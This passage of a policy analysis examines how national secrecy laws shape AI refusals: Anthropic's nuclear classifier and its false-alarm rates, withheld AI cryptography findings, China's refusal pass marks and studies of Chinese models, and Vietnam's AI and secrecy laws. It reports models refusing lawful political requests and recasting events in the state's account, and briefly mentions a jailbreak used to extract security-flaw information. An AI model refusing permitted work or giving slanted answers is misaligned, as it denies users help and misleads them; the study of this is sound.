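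The classifier's headline result was 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. It caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. Anthropic does not give the exact number of prompts, but if there were 300, about 80 were harmless.

Eighty harmless prompts would be too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. At 95% confidence, a test of 80 prompts with no false alarms rules out only false-alarm rates above about 3.7%.

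The difference matters because in real use nearly everyone who asks about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose that a million conversations touch on such subjects and that 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are real attempts to get help with a weapon. (These numbers are for illustration.) If the classifier performs as it did in the test, it will catch about 95 of the 100 and miss about five. How many harmless conversations it flags alongside them depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate:

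| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flagged conversations that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 49% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 9% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | about 0.3% |

Flagging none of 80 harmless prompts is consistent with every row of the table, and flagging none of 240 would rule out only the last row. The accuracy figure doesn't help either, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate on the same million conversations.

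Anthropic has since run the classifier on a percentage of live Claude traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. It caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it also wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, in which an AI system summarises and reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for live traffic, so it is hard to say which row of the table best matches it.

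Anthropic describes using the classifier to monitor conversations, with flags leading to further review. A false alarm then mostly burdens the company and intrudes on the user's privacy. If a developer used the same classifier to block answers, a false alarm would deny a user an answer. In the lower rows of the table, nearly everyone it blocked would be a student, engineer, journalist or other ordinary user.

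### The physicist in France or India

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided which labels were correct in Anthropic's test. A reactor physicist in Lyon or Mumbai who uses Claude is therefore judged by the NNSA's idea of a suspicious question, although France and India have their own nuclear arsenals and secrecy laws. Anthropic mentions no role for any other government in its account. The company also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so other developers' models could end up using the same definition.

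For weapon design, it may hardly matter that the definition is American. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the recognised nuclear powers, including France, promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. India has not joined, but a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all member states to have laws that keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A French or Indian official asked to list warning signs would probably have included most of what the Americans did. The case for applying one country's definition everywhere is unusually strong here, and much stronger than the case for suppressing an embarrassing diplomatic cable.

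There is less agreement outside weapon design. The treaty also recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to the fullest possible exchange of scientific information about it. Some peaceful techniques are also useful for weapons, including reprocessing, which separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Reprocessing is an established industry in France and part of India's long-term energy plans, but the United States gave up commercial reprocessing in the 1970s, partly for fear of proliferation. An American list could easily flag as suspicious a question that a French engineer would consider routine. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the NNSA's list does this, because Anthropic's account does not reproduce the list.

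### The encryption findings of 2026

Developers at least know from the Atomic Energy Act that a category of secret information exists. There is no such category for research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, and AI companies published their cryptographic results in the normal way for most of 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two new attacks, neither of which affected any system in use. One seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

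The next findings did concern cryptography in use, and the companies handled them very differently from the earlier ones. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the American post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

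Others had learned parts of this earlier in the week. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged the operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to the post-quantum standards. It mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies but gave no details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected some of the reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something." Prince told readers to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption.

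Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not identify the algorithms. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were not public were "for NSA".

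The US government heard first, then at least one ally and one large company, while everyone else got advice without the reasons for it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, studied which algorithms the NSA wanted replaced most urgently and inferred that a common type of elliptic curve was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. A model could draw the same inference from the government's press release alone, and would then be discussing something the government was trying to keep quiet.

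### Whether any law required the silence

The two companies cited no legal duty in their statement. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, referred instead to the companies' commitments in the "White House Accord" of 29 September 2026. According to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), six American AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the accord, and its commitments are voluntary.

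The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the closest thing American law has to a born-secret rule for technology in general, but it works through the patent system. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention described in a patent application would harm national security, the patent office can order the inventor to keep it secret. In 1978 the government imposed such orders on two encryption devices, one invented by a university professor and the other by a group of private inventors, and lifted both within months after protests. But a weakness in a mathematical problem is hardly something anyone would patent, and neither company has announced an application. Without an application, the Act would not normally apply.

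Export rules come closer to explaining the companies' conduct. They restrict sending certain technology for defeating encryption abroad, and they treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The companies might have needed a licence before letting some of their foreign staff see the methods, which could explain some of the care they took over who saw the findings. But the rules generally exempt published information and create no general duty to report a mathematical discovery to the government, so they do not explain why the government heard first or why it had a say in what the public learned.

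The Commerce Department, which runs most of these export controls, had shown in June 2026 how disruptive they can be. On Friday 12 June it barred Anthropic from giving its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States or to foreign nationals inside it, including the company's own employees. The ban thus depended partly on citizenship, which a chatbot normally does not check, and Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. The company had heard that the trigger was research on a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Ma (2026), in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, reports that Amazon researchers had used prompts to obtain information about security flaws, and that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read their paper, considered it defensive work. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted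 a transparent and fair process set out in statute. Foreign access resumed at least in part within weeks, since Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in July, and in November Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available.

The government may now want more than voluntary cooperation on cryptography. According to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and Anthropic has done so since October. The agency is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work of this kind, limit what commercial users can do, and see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. Voluntary review has a precedent in the early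 1980s, when some American cryptographers agreed, after the dispute over the secrecy orders, to send their papers to the NSA before publishing them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's right to decide who sees such work and when. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) adds a reason to distrust letting the government see the work first. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys government agencies would hold, and an outside researcher, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in it. Documents leaked in 2013 revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a standard for generating cryptographic keys to undermine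 it, and any code-breaking agency has an obvious reason to keep a weakness secret for a while.

The non-proliferation argument does not apply well to encryption. Nearly every government wants fewer people to know how to build a nuclear weapon. Every government also relies on encryption, but many would like to read everyone else's messages, and a government that learns of a weakness months before the rest gains an advantage over them. A French physicist loses little if Claude will not discuss bomb design, but a French cryptographer who wants to know whether the country's banks are safe has to try to break the algorithms those banks use, which is how researchers have always tested encryption.

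Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial models to prevent the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They announced no exception for users outside the United States or for researchers in any country. The NSA's proposals could go further. One of Reuters' sources said the US government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own work.

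## China: the state secrets law and the refusal tests for AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first test how often it refuses, and a national standard sets the pass marks. None of the American laws described so far regulates a model's behaviour so closely. China also has a very broad secrecy law, which binds every citizen. But the standard's list of forbidden content does not name state secrets, so the secrecy law affects a model's refusals only indirectly.

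### What counts as a state secret

China enacted its secrecy law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and again in February 2024. Article 2 of the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, that the authorities have identified through legal procedures, and that only a limited number of people may know for a limited time. The side-by-side comparison in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows that the wording of this definition has not changed since 2010. The law firm WilmerHale, in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), considers the definition ambiguous enough to leave the authorities discretion in enforcing it.

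Article 13 lists seven fields in which a matter can be secret: major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, state security and criminal investigation, and anything else the national secrecy administration designates. Information in these fields qualifies if a leak "may" harm national security and interests, a low threshold similar to the ones Nasu found in Germany and Poland.

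The economic field has covered information that other countries routinely publish. Until 2005, China treated the death tolls of natural disasters as state secrets. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for arranging the sale of a database on China's oil industry to an American consultancy. Xue told the court that people in the industry did not regard such information as secret. If the leaked radar report were Chinese, its performance figures would fall under defence, and officials could probably classify the chapter on cost overruns under defence or economic development. Article 13 contains nothing like the American ban on classifying information to prevent embarrassment.

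The secrets of political parties also count as state secrets if they meet the same conditions. In practice this mostly means the Communist Party. The 2024 revision wrote the Party's leadership over secrecy work into Article 3, but courts had already punished people for sharing party documents. In 2015 a court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison, later reduced to five, for sending one abroad. The document, usually called Document No. 9, warned officials against ideas such as constitutional democracy and press freedom. It contained no military information, and anyone outside China can read an English translation online.

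A matter becomes secret when an official body identifies it as one, so the system relies partly on what Nasu called source-based protection. Article 14 sets three levels of secrecy according to expected harm, much as the American order does. Officials classify using lists of secret matters that the secrecy administration draws up with other central bodies. The administration's 2025 rules, *国家秘密定密管理规定*, require each list to give the name of every secret matter, its level, how long it stays secret and who may know it. They also require officials to classify as little and as precisely as possible. This could make the system narrower in practice than Article 13 suggests. But the lists go only to a "relevant range" of people, so a company cannot simply look up what its model should withhold. When prosecutors bring a leak case, the secrecy authorities themselves certify whether the information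 was a state secret.

### A duty on everyone

Article 5 of the Chinese law places the duty to keep secrets on all state bodies, armed forces, political parties, enterprises, other organisations and citizens, whereas in the United States the duty falls mainly on people with official access. In *保守国家秘密,没有“局外人”* ("in keeping state secrets, there are no outsiders", roughly), an essay for China's national security education day, Ren (2026) complains that some people still think secrecy concerns only government offices and staff with access to secrets.

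A Chinese AI company is an enterprise, so it has the duty too, even if no one ever gave it a secret. The revised law also has more specific rules for network operators, according to an official interview translated by the newsletter writer Geotechnopolit in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* They must help investigate suspected leaks. If they find information online that may reveal a state secret, they must promptly report it and deal with it, which can include deleting it. This rule makes sense only if information can stay secret after it is published. Under the Tshwane Principles, information that had spread widely enough would be presumed no longer secret.

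Lawmakers probably had posts and web pages in mind, and a chatbot's private answer may not count as "published". But a company that must delete a leaked radar report from its social network has little reason to let its chatbot summarise the same report.

The revision also covers data that become secret when combined. The mosaic theory appears here as a principle in a statute rather than a government's argument in court. A developer could remove every leaked document from the training data and still have a model that infers something the authorities regard as secret.

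### Two readings of "work secrets"

Article 64, which is new, requires government agencies and related entities to protect "work secrets". A work secret is information they produce or obtain in their work that is not a state secret but could have adverse effects if leaked. The article leaves the details to separate rules.

In *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, the law firm Winston & Strawn points out that the law does not clearly define work secrets, and concludes that the revision, together with new legislation in Hong Kong, broadens the information that China's secrecy regime covers. This worry is understandable, because almost any internal document could have some adverse effect if it leaked. CBL Translations, a translator of Chinese laws, adds that agencies can change what counts as a work secret through later rules.

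According to Geotechnopolit, Article 64 reflects a common drafting technique in which Chinese legislators keep provisions general to leave room for whoever writes the detailed rules later. The Civil Servant Law of 2005 had already required officials to keep "work secrets". During the revision, a committee of the National People's Congress said that work secrets are not state secrets and therefore recommended separate rules for them. Geotechnopolit compares them to the American category of "controlled unclassified information", which agencies protect but do not classify.

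The text supports the narrower reading, because Article 64 requires public bodies to protect their own information, whereas Article 5 gives everyone a duty. But Geotechnopolit concedes that the 2023 revision of the Anti-Espionage Law had already extended a similar duty to the public, requiring citizens and organisations to keep any counter-espionage work secrets they know. If the separate rules did the same for work secrets in general, the cost chapter of the radar report would be off limits to a Chinese chatbot even if no official had classified it.

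A cautious developer may train its model to refuse questions about internal government documents without waiting to find out which reading is right. It loses little by refusing, and it cannot easily estimate the consequences of answering a question it should have refused.

### From the law to a pass mark

Chinese regulators usually leave censorship to companies and check how well they do it. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), describe how the government extended this approach to AI. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that endangers national security and interests, harms the nation's image, incites separatism or undermines social stability. Under Article 17, services that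 could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they open to the public.

The regulator enforces these rules. In a campaign from April to July 2025, it had companies strengthen their filters for politically sensitive content, and it named BaiChuan and 360 among the firms that had made changes. By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian affairs.

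The 2023 measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. Whether they apply depends on where the users are, so a Chinese company that serves only people outside the mainland does not need to meet them.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets numerical tests for phrases like "harming the nation's image", which are too vague for an engineer to know which answers to block. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud among the organisations that drafted it. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but CEIAS describes its tests as part of getting approval for public release. CSET is less sure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies release new models so fast.

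Appendix A of the standard sorts unwanted content into 31 types of risk in five groups. The first group has eight types and covers violations of core socialist values, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The second has nine types of discrimination. The others cover commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Developers must build a library of at least 10,000 keywords for the first two groups and update it every week. They also need three banks of test questions, which they update every month. Appendix B sets out the tests:

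| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 | All 31 types of risk | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | The 17 types in the first two groups | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, as well as gender, health and other subjects | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

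An answer is acceptable in the general test if it contains none of the 31 risks. A model could therefore do well by refusing everything, so the test in the last row limits refusals. With a sample of 300, a model fails if it refuses more than 15 questions that it should answer. Some of these questions must be about China's political system and its "heroic martyrs", so a developer cannot block Chinese politics as a subject, and the model has to discuss it in a way the authorities accept.

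But the 5% limit offers less protection than it seems to. The test questions are not public, and CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write their own. A company that writes its own can fill the test with easy questions about geography and festivals, then comfortably pass a model that refuses many harmless questions close to a sensitive subject.

The standard applies at most of the stages where rules can shape a model. Developers must filter all training data, and they may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". They must make safety a main measure of quality during training. Once the service is running, they must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content. A person in China who keeps asking about a leaked document may therefore be refused an answer and suspended from the service.

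The definition of "model-generated content" may be the part of the standard that matters most for copies of a model that leave China. It covers the model's direct output before any other processing, and the 90% pass mark applies to that output. A developer therefore cannot meet the mark by putting a classifier in front of a model that would otherwise answer freely. It has to change the model itself, and those changes remain in any weights it publishes.

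### Where state secrets fit into the tests

Appendix A lists trade secrets under commercial violations but does not mention state secrets. State secrets can still fall under two of the eight types of content in the first group. One is content that endangers "national security and national interest" or harms the national image. The other is a catch-all for content prohibited by other laws and regulations, such as the State Secrets Law.

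For each of these two types, the standard requires at least 50 general test questions and at least 20 questions that a model should refuse. A developer could meet both quotas with questions about insulting the flag or undermining the army, and include none about leaked documents. A model can therefore pass every test in Appendix B without anyone checking how it handles state secrets.

Good test questions about secrets would also be hard to write, because a test of whether a model reveals a particular secret has to contain that secret or something close to it. A keyword library has the same problem. American officials gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for its nuclear classifier, but the Chinese standard does not mention any similar arrangement. Companies probably rely on rough signs instead, such as classification markings, the names of weapons programmes or words like "leaked". If so,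 their models will refuse many questions about public information and answer some questions that touch on real secrets but contain none of the expected words.

### How often Chinese models refuse

There are no good public tests of secrets, so the best available evidence concerns politics. In a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, Pan and Xu asked nine models, four from China and five from the United States, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

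When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Some of the Chinese models' answers were worse than a refusal. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that censorship of the Chinese-language text they learn from is not the only reason Chinese models refuse, because otherwise they should have answered far more freely in English. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious about everything.

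Pan and Xu warn that their study does not show that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM refused least of the Chinese models and was the only one released before the 2023 measures took effect, which would fit if regulation were the cause. But ChatGLM came out of a university, whose developers may have had different priorities from the start, and one model is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

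Most of the models in the study date from 2023, and developers have since replaced all of them. In April 2026 CEIAS tested four newer ones: DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5. It asked the same 40 questions, most of them unrelated to China, about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. Claude, another AI model, scored each answer by how far official Chinese positions had displaced discussion of the country in question. Kimi, for example, answered a question about Australia's view of the international order largely by praising China's view.

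On the ten most affected topics, Chinese official content dominated 24% of the answers in English and 59% in Mandarin. The share rose from 41% in English to 83% in Mandarin for Kimi, from 35% to 75% for DeepSeek and from 8% to 62% for GLM, but stayed at about 14% for Qwen. On Taiwan, Qwen was the strictest of the four and failed to give a useful answer to 97.5% of the questions, including one about food. CEIAS asked each question only once in each language. It reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various hosting companies, and some of those may have added their own instructions.

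The CEIAS results are not refusal rates, so they cannot show whether the newer models refuse more or less than the older ones. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured refusals in a September 2026 experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in an invented place. Kimi gave practical advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but would not do so for Chinese cities.

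This is stronger evidence than a comparison of Chinese and American models, because each model serves as its own control. General caution cannot explain why a model would help with a petition in Canada but refuse the same one in Beijing. The Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government, so criticism alone does not explain the refusals. American models showed the same pattern more weakly. Liu and colleagues do not claim to know what caused it, and could not tell whether the refusals came from the models' weights or from filters around them.

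Liu and colleagues' experiment complicates Pan and Xu's finding about language. When they repeated the requests in Chinese, the gap between China and foreign countries shrank by 42 percentage points. Part of the reason is that the models avoided the request without openly refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels, in 23% of their Chinese answers but only 2% of their English ones. Counting only refusals would therefore make the models look more open in Chinese than they are.

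Chinese models also seem to be moving over time from refusing to discuss sensitive subjects to promoting the government's account of them. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed politically sensitive pictures to nine models that can interpret images, and in some tests asked about the same subjects in text alone. Across four generations of Qwen, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers that promoted the government's account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%. Typical answers described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade" and a detention camp as a training centre.

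The exact size of this rise is uncertain because the human experts who checked a sample often disagreed about what counts as promoting the official account, and the four Qwen models differ in size and design. But one would expect a rise given the pass marks. A developer whose model may refuse no more than 5% of ordinary questions about China's history and political system, and must also avoid forbidden content, has good reason to teach it acceptable answers. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

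The shift would make it harder to detect that a secret is being withheld, because users who get a refusal at least know to look elsewhere. If a user asks what the leaked radar report found and reads that the radar met its targets, they have no such warning.

### What open-weight copies carry abroad

Many of China's leading models are open-weight, and companies around the world run and adapt them. The standard requires keyword checks for models that run on a user's own device, but a developer in Brazil who downloads only the weights has no reason to add those checks. The developer's copy still has the refusals that the model learned in training.

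There is good evidence that some of the refusals come from the models' weights. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, a February 2026 paper on questions about Taiwan, summarises earlier research on DeepSeek's R1 model. That research found that R1 censored political answers in several languages, and that the behaviour passed to models "distilled" from it (trained on its outputs). A filter on DeepSeek's own servers could not have caused that. All nine models that Yang and colleagues tested were also open-weight.

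Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which counters foreign influence campaigns, published tests of what happens when developers build on Chinese models. *Guided Intelligence* reports that the developers struggled to remove the official guidance embedded in the models. It also warns that people in the European Union could use a chatbot built on a Chinese model without knowing its origin.

Other tests were more encouraging. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". In February 2025 the American company Perplexity had already published a version of R1 further trained to remove the censorship.

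These findings can be reconciled. Someone who wants to remove a particular refusal and knows which questions to test can often succeed. But a company that adapts a Chinese model to answer questions about insurance has no reason to test it on Chinese politics, so it will probably leave the refusals in place and may never discover them. Refusals that nobody looks for are therefore the most likely to survive, and these could easily include refusals about state secrets.

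The language of the question also matters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from late 2025, and found that its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese government's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. So a Chinese speaker in Singapore may get answers shaped more by mainland rules than an English speaker in Shanghai who uses the same copy. A model's training can in effect make language a connecting factor, though no legislature would choose it as one.

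In this way, a rule written for the public in mainland China can affect people it does not legally cover. A developer in Brazil only has to choose a cheap and capable model. The developer does not have to agree to follow Chinese law, and the Chinese government does not have to claim authority over users there.

### Political questions as a stand-in for secrets

None of these tests was designed to measure how models handle state secrets, though political sensitivity and secrecy overlap in cases like Gao Yu's. Pan and Xu included a question about her and marked an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey that she is a journalist who was arrested. The question covers public facts about her rather than the contents of the document she went to prison for, and a model might discuss her case but refuse to summarise the document.

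Most of the subjects in the political tests are not secret. The Chinese government does not want people to discuss the 1989 protests, but many people over fifty remember them, so knowledge of them is not confined to a limited number of people. Many real secrets have little to do with politics. The coordinates of an oil well or the range of a missile would probably not trigger a filter for dissidents and separatists. High refusal rates on political questions could therefore overstate how well Chinese models protect secrets, or understate it if developers have added filters for military subjects that nobody outside the companies has tested.

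Liu and colleagues' method would work well for a direct test. A researcher could ask a model to estimate the range of a Chinese missile from published articles, then ask the same about a French and an American one. The researcher could also paste in Document No. 9, ask for a summary, and compare the response with the model's response to a leaked party document from another country. If an open-weight copy with no system prompt or outside filter refused only the requests about China, its weights would contain something very close to a Chinese secrecy rule.

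## Vietnam and Hong Kong: secrecy laws that reach AI and conduct abroad

Unlike the secrecy laws described so far, Vietnam's has mentioned artificial intelligence since March 2026. Hong Kong's 2024 security ordinance does not mention AI, but it can apply to disclosures made in other countries. A foreign developer with no office in either place has little reason to fear a trial. But Vietnam can cut the developer off from its Vietnamese users, and that threat may be enough to change what a model says there.

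### Secrets by official list

Vietnam's *Law on Protection of State Secrets* (2025) defines a state secret as important information that a competent official has determined to be secret, that "has not been made public", and whose disclosure is likely to harm the country. The thirteen fields it covers include defence, foreign affairs, state audits, the health of senior leaders, national exam questions, and press information that "adversely affects" politics or security. The radar report's performance figures would fall under weapons and equipment, and its chapter on cost overruns would fall under defence budgets or audits.

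Officials may classify information in these fields as a state secret only if it is on an official list. Ministers and the heads of other central bodies compile the lists for their own sectors, the Communist Party's central office compiles the Party's list, and the Prime Minister decides on all of them. The law also forbids officials to use secrecy to conceal violations.

Vietnam and China both rely on lists, but the Vietnamese government published many of those it issued under the previous law. These remain in force until new ones replace them. A developer can therefore look up some of the categories, but not whether an official has classified a particular document.

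Duy Thanh (2025), in *National Assembly adopts amended Law on Protection of State Secrets*, reports that 434 of 436 deputies voted for the law. The public security minister, Luong Tam Quang, told them that the revision narrows the scope of state secrets to suit economic development and digital transformation. The ban on labelling unlisted information as secret supports his claim. But an entry such as information that "adversely affects the political situation" gives whoever writes a list a lot of discretion.

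### The ban on using AI against secrets

Article 5 forbids "using artificial intelligence or new technologies to infringe upon state secrets" but does not define "infringe". Using an AI agent to break into a ministry's network would surely count, but it is less clear whether asking a chatbot to summarise a leaked document would. Other clauses of the article already forbid unlawfully collecting, copying, providing or transferring secrets by any means, so the AI clause may add little in ordinary cases.

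Major General Nguyen Viet Dung, the defence ministry's director of legal affairs, gives the official reasons in the National Defence Journal's *The entire Army thoroughly grasps and effectively implements the Law on Protection* (2026). He says that information and cyber warfare have made secrecy more urgent and that the 2018 law had not kept pace with technology.

The strictest practical rules apply to people who handle secrets. They may not draft or store secrets on a computer connected to the internet, except as the law on cryptography and related laws allow. A 2026 decree repeats this rule for computers that send and receive secret electronic documents, according to Phạm, in *Computers used to send and receive state secret documents are only connected*. In November 2026 the science minister, Vũ Hải Quân, said that officials must not put secret data into AI tools to ask questions about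 it (VietNamNet's *Cán bộ, công chức, viên chức không được đưa dữ liệu mật* (2026)). An official who pastes a secret report into a public chatbot breaks these rules before the model answers, so the model cannot prevent the breach by refusing.

The secrecy law also makes state and Party bodies responsible for deploying AI to protect secrets, within the limits of this and other laws. It does not describe the AI systems to be used, though scanning outgoing email for secrets would be an obvious use.

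### Who would answer for a summary

Directive 24 is a real Vietnamese document on which to test these rules. The Communist Party's Politburo issued it in 2023 as an internal instruction on national security, and The 88 Project, a human rights group based in the United States, published the text in 2024. Suppose the directive was properly classified and someone asks an American company's chatbot to summarise it.

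It is unclear whether the directive is still a secret. The definition covers only information that "has not been made public", so a defence lawyer could argue that The 88 Project ended the directive's secrecy by publishing it. A prosecutor would reply that only an official release counts. That reading fits the rest of the law better. The law does not list a leak as a ground for declassification, and its ban on disseminating secrets online would achieve little if one illegal upload made it legal for everyone else to copy the secret.

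If the directive is still secret, liability depends on who did what, and where. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes four roles: the developer, who builds or trains a system; the provider, who puts it on the market under its own name; the deployer, who uses it in a business or service; and the user. The law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam, and Morrison Foerster, a law firm, reads the implementing decree as covering foreign entities in all four roles. Coverage therefore depends on where the activity takes place, so a company that sells chatbot subscriptions to people in Hanoi is probably covered even if its servers are in Oregon.

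The user in Vietnam is the most exposed legally. Pasting the text into the model arguably transfers a secret over the internet, and posting the summary disseminates one. A deployer, such as a Vietnamese news site that publishes the model's summary, is the next most exposed because it has staff and property in the country and chose to publish.

The case against the American company is weaker, whether as provider or developer. The AI law forbids developing or providing a system "for" illegal purposes, and companies don't build general chatbots for the purpose of leaking Party directives. Vietnam's cybersecurity law forbids "deliberately" disclosing state secrets. The Criminal Code, as it stood in 2025, also punished deliberate disclosure, with up to fifteen years in prison. It held companies liable only for a fixed list of offences that did not include this one, so prosecutors would have had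 to charge an individual. An engineer who has never heard of Directive 24 has not deliberately disclosed it. That defence becomes much weaker if the chatbot keeps summarising the document after the police have written to the company about it.

A developer that only publishes open weights has even less connection to Vietnam. If a firm in Da Nang downloads the model and offers it to customers, that firm becomes the provider, and the developer may have no activity in Vietnam.

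Vietnam's AI law does not obviously apply if the user is in France. The secrecy law has no clause on acts abroad, but under the Criminal Code, Vietnam claimed jurisdiction over foreigners whose crimes abroad harmed its interests. As the law is written, Vietnam could therefore prosecute someone for a summary that an American company's model generated for a reader in France.

### Removal requests

In practice, a foreign company is more likely to get a removal request than a criminal charge. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires domestic and foreign companies that provide internet services in Vietnam to delete unlawful content within 24 hours of a police request, or within six hours in a national security emergency. The requirement covers state secrets and "work secrets", a loosely defined category that also appears in China's law.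 The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, in *Law on Cybersecurity comes into operation on 1 July 2026*, describes the statute as having extraterritorial effect. The statute does bind foreign companies, but the duty to remove content applies only to those that serve Vietnam.

The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026) sets out the procedure and describes the duty as blocking or removing information "in Vietnam". A company can apparently comply by geoblocking and leave its answers elsewhere unchanged.

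These rules suit social networks better than chatbots. A social network can delete a post about Directive 24, but a chatbot writes a new summary for each person who asks, so its provider would have to add a filter or an instruction for Vietnamese users. It is also unclear whether the decree covers chatbots, because it defines the services it covers mainly in terms of telecommunications. But the list of foreign businesses that may have to open a local office includes "online applications" and services that handle information through online chats, which is broad enough to include ChatGPT.

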